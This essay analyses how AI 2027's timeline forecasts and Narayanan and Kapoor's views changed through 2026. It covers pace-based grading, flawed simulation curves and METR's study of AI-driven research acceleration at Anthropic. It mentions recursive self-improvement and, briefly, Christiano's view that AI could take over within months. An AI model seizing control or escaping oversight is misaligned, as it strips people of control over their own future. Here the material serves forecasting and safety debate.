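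In November, after METR estimated how much AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, the forecasters moved much further. In their update, they all expect the Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company would prefer to a team of the world's best researchers working without AI, to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a milestone very similar to strong AGI. Anyone near the top of that range no longer thinks strong AGI will probably arrive after 2028. Someone at 35% would reach the same conclusion by adding only 15 percentage points for arrival during 2028.

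When the essay appeared, readers had some reason to trust this point more than most forecasts, because people who had written a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2027 were predicting, against their reputation, that it would come later. But everyone involved had seen the same models and test results in 2025, so they could also have made the same mistakes. Agreement between opponents shows that a claim isn't what divides them. It is weaker evidence that the claim is true, and how much weaker depends on whether they reached it separately. On the *AI 2027* side, the claim came from the middle of a wide range of dates, while Narayanan and Kapoor based it on a theory about obstacles. These look like separate routes to the same answer, but the first never gave a date far past 2029.

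The shared policies have lasted better because few of them depended on when strong AGI would arrive. Outside audits and whistleblower protections would be useful whether it were two years away or fifty. The warning about a secret explosion in capabilities has become more urgent for one side, and the other loses nothing by supporting it. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in their guide that they cared more about common ground on policy than about agreement in beliefs.

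That common ground doesn't cover what Lifland and colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027*, now want most: an industry-wide pause, or at least a much slower pace, followed by an international agreement. They called for this on 10 November 2026. The same day, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) criticised people who treat slowing AI's capabilities as the main way to keep society safe. They think such people wrongly assume, as the heads of AI companies do, that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle in society. They prefer a wide range of defences, and consider society's resilience the most neglected.

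### What became of the joint metrics

The joint essay ended by calling for measurements that could show early on which of the two futures was coming. It said that joint work on them was under way and told readers to "stay tuned". Thirteen months later, no joint set seems to have appeared. The nearest thing is CRUX, a project that gives AI agents long, messy real-world tasks and has people study the results closely instead of grading them automatically. According to Princeton's *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor worked with fifteen others on the paper that introduced it. Their co-authors include Helen Toner and Steve Newman, but not Carlini or anyone from the *AI 2027* team.

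Narayanan and Kapoor's public position has changed more in emphasis than in substance. In September 2025, they thought AI researchers were nowhere near recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI. In a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that AI was advancing very rapidly in both software engineering and AI research. He argued that the "normal technology" framework is correct "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, and he thinks no laboratory achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work.

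By November, Narayanan and Kapoor were starting a non-profit with Rishi Bommasani, and the first item on its research agenda was measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor haven't adopted the other side's forecast. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) still call some of the most ambitious attempts to automate all human work "deeply unpromising" on technical and economic grounds. But the two camps now agree that automated AI research is worth watching closely, which was far from clear when Alexander complained that Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned it.

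Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has improved quickly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. When CRUX had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. *AI 2027* instead relies mainly on estimates of how much faster research goes when people and AI work together. Both findings can be true, since an AI that can't produce a good paper alone can still save its human colleagues a great deal of time.

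The findings will be harder to reconcile if *AI 2027* is right about 2027. An AI that a company would prefer to the world's best researchers should be able to write a paper that expert reviewers accept. CRUX plans to repeat its test regularly with better models. If agents are still failing it badly at the end of 2027, the November forecast will look much too early. If they pass, Narayanan and Kapoor will lose their best current evidence that automated research is some way off, though they could still argue that its effects on everyone else will take decades.

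## How is a scenario scored when it is partly right?

Both camps' latest forecasts can be tested at the end of 2027, but *AI 2027* has been open to checking against events since April 2025. Its authors have graded it twice. They found that events were roughly following the path it described, at about two-thirds to three-quarters of the speed. Then in November 2026 they concluded that one part of the scenario, AI's acceleration of AI research, was ahead of schedule.

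### Estimating a pace

The next day's weather is enough to score a forecast of a 70% chance of rain. A detailed scenario is harder to score because it makes hundreds of claims, mostly without probabilities. If one failed claim makes the whole scenario false, then every detailed scenario is false, and a good one scores no better than a bad one. Counting the claims that came true is fairer, but it rewards easy predictions. It also treats an event that comes three months late like one that never comes, which is a serious fault when the dispute is about speed.

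Lifland and Kokotajlo write a detailed, dated scenario and later check whether events are roughly following it or heading somewhere else. If events are following it, they estimate how fast events are moving compared with the scenario and shift the remaining dates to match.

OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June 2025, two or three months later. OpenAI didn't reach that figure until October, so by this measure events moved at well under half the scenario's pace.

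The third step requires judgement and can't be done by formula alone. If companies' revenue soared while their models stopped improving, someone could still average the two to get a pace, but that pace wouldn't describe the scenario, because events would be following a different course.

### Hits and misses

The first grading, in February 2026, covered the predictions for 2025.

| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
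|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Speed-up of AI research by AI | Rising through 2025 | By the end of 2025, about where the scenario had started |

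The last row shows no progress, but the team had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the starting point in early 2025. It did so because a randomised trial by METR found that open-source developers took longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team first expected the speed-up to grow from 1.1 to 1.2, and later decided that it had grown from 1.0 to 1.1. The growth is the same, but measured from the original starting point of 1.1, the pace is zero.

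Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the scenario's descriptions to be on pace. Companies did advertise AI agents as personal assistants, few people used them, and coding agents did much better. These judgments are the least reliable part of the grading, because Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work and some of the claims were close to certain when they wrote them, as they acknowledge about a passage on how companies train models.

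In their August grading, Lifland and colleagues found clearer misses in the scenario's account of mid-2026. China had not, as far as they could tell, merged its AI projects into a national effort, and American companies were probably less secure than in the scenario. The largest error was about how much AI would worry the public, at least as measured by the survey they had chosen.

### How the averaging changes the answer

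In February the headline figure was 65% of the pace the scenario depicted. The team got 58–66% by averaging over categories of prediction, but the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

Averaging by prediction gives a higher figure than averaging by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. Suppose those seven ran at 90% of the predicted pace, and four other categories had two predictions each, all at 50%. The average would be 69% across predictions and 58% across categories. The team preferred to average by category because it is most uncertain about how capable an AI a given amount of computing power will produce. That seems reasonable, and it gave the less flattering figure.

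An older forecast shows how much one wrong input can matter. A comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading quotes a retrospective on Cotra's and Davidson's models of AI timelines. Both came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power the money would buy, but they expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, the expected rate gives about a fourfold improvement and the real one more than two hundredfold, yet a grader who averaged the scores for each input would have given them a decent mark.

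By August the estimate had risen to 70–90%, and the team used 75% as its working figure. Some of the rise may come from a change in which predictions were graded. The team replaced expired predictions with current ones, which removed the mid-2025 benchmark scores, including the bad miss on SWE-bench. The replacement was sensible, but it means that comparing the two gradings doesn't show how much AI progress sped up between them.

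The result for time horizons depended on which forecast line the team compared with the data. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the team's original model, in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. But the graph the team had shared with the scenario contained an error, and the time horizon was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on that graph, or about a third slower.

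By the end of 2026, the time horizon reaches about three working weeks on the original model's path, but about a year on a path that the team drew by hand with its newer model to match the scenario's speed.

### From a pace to a date

To convert a pace into a date, we divide the months between publication and the event in the scenario by the pace. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive after 23/0.65, or about 35 months, in March 2028.

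| In the scenario | Months after April 2025 | At 65% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 21 | December 2027 | August 2027 |
| March 2027: superhuman coder | 23 | March 2028 | October 2027 |
| December 2027: superintelligence | 32 | May 2029 | October 2028 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo said that at 65% the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Their end date matches the table and their start date matches its first row, so they seem to have counted from the beginning of 2027 instead of from the superhuman coder's arrival in March. They then moved the range to mid-2028 through mid-2030 because they expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly.

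In August the team estimated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress ran at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 if it ran at 60%. Working backwards from either date puts its arrival in the scenario around December 2026, a few months before the superhuman coder, which the team regards as a somewhat stronger milestone.

All these conversions assume that one ratio holds for the whole scenario. But its account of 2025 mostly extends existing trends, while its account of 2027 depends on AI speeding up its own development. Someone who expects AI to remain a normal technology could accept every trend in the 2025 account and still reject the 2027 one. We can therefore learn a good deal from grading 2025 about when a takeoff would start if there is one, but very little about whether there will be one.

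### The curve behind the dates

The team had supported its dates with a computer simulation. In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, criticized it in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. One of the simulation's two methods extrapolated METR's time horizon. It started from 15-minute tasks, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months, and ran until the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder, which Lifland set at ten years of human work.

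The forecasters gave about 40% of their probability to ordinary exponential growth. They gave about as much to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. On that curve, the time needed for *n* doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The total never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* gets. Whatever time horizon the curve starts from, it therefore reaches an infinite one around the end of 2028. The next table shows the effect, counting a year of work as 2,000 hours and ignoring any help from AI along the way.

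| Starting time horizon | Doublings to reach ten years of work | Ordinary exponential | Faster curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 billionths of a second | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

On the faster curve, an AI that could barely do anything would be only eight months behind the real one. When a Reddit user put a starting value that low into the team's full simulation, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, but the median moved to 2035 because the simulation also included ordinary exponential growth.

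As titotal accepts, a curve that breaks down at the extremes can still be a fair approximation over a few years. But it needs some support from data or theory, and titotal found the team's arguments for it weak. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them. GPT-4 was reportedly released seven months after its training ended, and Grok 3 after one month. If two models with those delays came out 24 months apart, their training ended 30 months apart, so real progress was slower than the release dates suggest. This counts against the team's curve, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument. The simulation had also treated the 10% figure as certain, although it affected the results more than almost anything else.

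Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it was published and released an improved model the same month. He accepted several points but still thought the model was the least bad one available, and that publishing it let other people see and attack the reasoning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, valued the critique but thought it sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data. *The practical value of flawed models* is by an admirer of the critique who had earlier run the simulation with almost no weight on the faster curve because it looked suspicious, without noticing how strange the curve was.

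The critique is convincing about the model, but it doesn't show what the right date is, since a bad argument for 2027 isn't evidence for 2040. Lifland had never relied on the model's output alone. Its median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, and he had moved his own to 2030 to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet.

On the last day of 2025 the AI Futures Project released a rebuilt model, which still used time horizons to forecast when coding would be fully automated. In August 2026 the team added two other methods, one based on revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. A simple version of the last method uses three of Kokotajlo's estimates: AI was making programmers twice as fast, the gain above normal speed would double every five months, and an Automated Coder would mean a twentyfold speed-up. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months,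 so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

In the full model, all three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, and he took this as a reason for more confidence. It is only a modest reason, because he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the team admits that it may have leaned unconsciously towards its existing views.

### Later, then earlier

The team has changed its milestones as well as its dates, so the table groups the forecasts by milestone.

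| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| AGI | November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| Automated Coder | Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | August 2026 | About the end of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
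| Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

Kokotajlo's forecast was 2028 in both April 2025 and April 2026, but the first was for AGI and the second was for automated coding, which comes earlier. His timeline was therefore still longer in April 2026 than when the scenario appeared. In August the team also clarified that its forecasts would from then on assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Some earlier forecasts may have allowed for governments slowing it down.

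The April revision was based on both measurements and impressions. Kokotajlo and colleagues had new results for three models, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That second change removes 1.6 doublings, which brings his forecast forward by about six months at his new rate, roughly a third of the whole shift. The team also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting automated research even sooner.

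### What METR found at Anthropic

The November revision was mainly a response to an eleven-week study, from August to October 2026, in which a small METR team investigated whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on training compute, staffing and models, including some unreleased ones. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

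The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the index for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models gave 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

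METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Lifland and colleagues used this figure in November and calculated that it put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

Whether reality is ahead of the scenario, and by how much, depends heavily on which estimate is used. The scenario gives a multiplier for algorithmic progress, which it treats as about half of all progress, so an overall multiplier of 1.7 corresponds to an algorithmic multiplier of about 2.4. The scenario reaches 2.4 around the start of 2027, so this crude conversion puts reality only a month or two ahead. METR's estimate of 1.4 converts to about 1.6, which the scenario passes in the first half of 2026, putting reality several months behind.

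Progress can be behind the scenario on most measures and ahead on research speed-up, just as a car can be behind schedule while going faster than planned. Oddly, though, research speed-up was among the measures furthest behind in both gradings, the second less than three months earlier. Either it rose very suddenly, or at least one of the estimates was badly off.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but took no part in the study, explains why doubling the pace of progress would be such a large change. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Researchers' labour is only one input to better algorithms, alongside computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine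 times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner, which raises the required speed-up to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, while Kokotajlo's August estimate, which covered only coding, was two times.

Outsiders can't check the most important part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible readings. METR did, however, question part of Anthropic's account. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but says they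 may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### From doubled speed to 2027

Even the team's most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. When a model is that surprised, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Take a reader who trusted the model and started at 4%. They think METR would report such a figure 60% of the time if it were true, and 10% of the time if the real speed-up were smaller. After the report they should be at

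(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%

The team moved much further than this reader would, so it must have trusted METR more or its own model less. The team says other evidence also played a part.

It then estimated the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste" (its skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
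| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the old model that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The last method is the most doubtful. It treats METR's estimate as exact and relies on the few runs extreme enough to match it, in a model that had just failed. Also requiring the speed-up to be only 1.2 in May gives a later date. The simpler methods don't need the old model to be right, but they use mostly the same recent data, much of it from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate results would be.

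Tadepalli (2026), who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, makes two objections in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. One is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration, but companies also use compute for experiments, and an increase in that use could explain much of it. If so, AI is causing less of the acceleration, and there is less of a feedback loop to extrapolate.

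Tadepalli's other objection is that many people with long timelines already thought AI might automate AI research and then stall for lack of data from other fields. METR's report gives no evidence on whether AI would stall at that point. This objection counts more against the team's 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at nearly everything before 2028 than against its forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

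Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the acceleration unsurprising. He says a sceptic looking only at public models could see one jump in the spring and otherwise no change in trend, but the internal models rule out that reading. He points out that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. If Anthropic's estimate was credible, forecasters should have made part of their November revision in September.

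### When is a change of mind noise?

By November 2026 the team had lengthened its timelines, then shortened them, and ended up close to where it began. This is not in itself a sign of bad judgement, because people who weigh evidence properly can't predict which way they will next revise a forecast. Some of their revisions will therefore reverse earlier ones.

There is a limit to how much they should move, however. A forecaster's uncertainty about an event can be measured as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For someone whose present probability is the average of their possible later ones, the following holds:

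average squared change in *p* = average fall in *p*(1 − *p*)

Ann, from the example about evaluators, was at 20% and had a 60% chance of moving to 26% and a 40% chance of moving to 11%. Her average squared change is 0.6 × 0.06² + 0.4 × 0.09² = 0.0054. Her uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.16 to an average of 0.1546. So large movements should usually leave a forecaster surer of the answer.

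Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by the end of 2028 goes from 40% to 20% and then to 50%. The squared changes add up to 0.13, but the forecaster's uncertainty has risen slightly, from 0.24 to 0.25. Real surprises could cause one such reversal, but a forecaster who makes them year after year is overreacting to news.

Nobody can apply this test to the team's table, because the milestones keep changing. The team could fix that by publishing a probability for the same event in every update. The record does give reasons for the changes in dates. The move to later dates in 2025 came partly from repairing a faulty model, the April move partly from new measurements, and the November move mainly from an outside investigation. It is reassuring that these are different pieces of evidence. The weakest reason is Kokotajlo's change of threshold after seeing one impressive AI model, since the next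 disappointing one could as easily reverse it.

The revisions were also small compared with the forecasters' stated uncertainty. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070, according to Lifland and colleagues. Lifland's range spans 43 years, so an 18-month shift in the median within it is hardly a change of mind.

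Lifland's remarks on his old forecast show the risk of grading too early. In August he wrote that his 2030 median for a superhuman coder now looked more accurate than the model's date of December 2028. Three months later he thought an even more capable AI would probably arrive in 2027, which makes the model's date look better than his. No superhuman coder had appeared in the meantime. He had judged his old forecast against his current one, which then changed.

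### Vindicated or refuted?

In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* called the scenario's mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated", though it conceded that these were the easiest to check. It judged that everything due in August had essentially happened by the end of September, and estimated that reality was about a month behind the scenario. But the best SWE-bench score was still below the predicted 85% at the end of the year. A one-month lag after four or five months is also about a fifth of the elapsed time, and if the lag grows in proportion, the superhuman coder would arrive about half a year late.

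The opposite mistake was to treat the team's longer timelines as a retraction. In January 2026 the team published a post to correct "common misunderstandings" about how its forecasts had changed. When the scenario appeared, most of its authors already had medians later than 2027, so moving them back a few more years made the depicted dates less likely but still possible. Anyone who declared the scenario wrong that winter was scoring it by its authors' opinions, which had reversed by the following November.

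That reversal isn't a vindication either. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists other people who moved their forecasts earlier after METR's report. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz notes that many sceptics remain. When several people revise their forecasts after reading the same report, an onlooker should treat the report as one piece of evidence.

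Grading by pace can keep a scenario from ever being judged wrong, and this weakness will matter more as 2027 goes on. If no superhuman coder exists in March 2027, the team can say that events are running at 75% of the scenario's pace and wait until October. If none exists then, it can say 65% and wait until March 2028. Each step would be reasonable, but the team could keep extending the deadline indefinitely. It could prevent this by naming now the pace, or the missing event, at which it would conclude that the world is on a different path.
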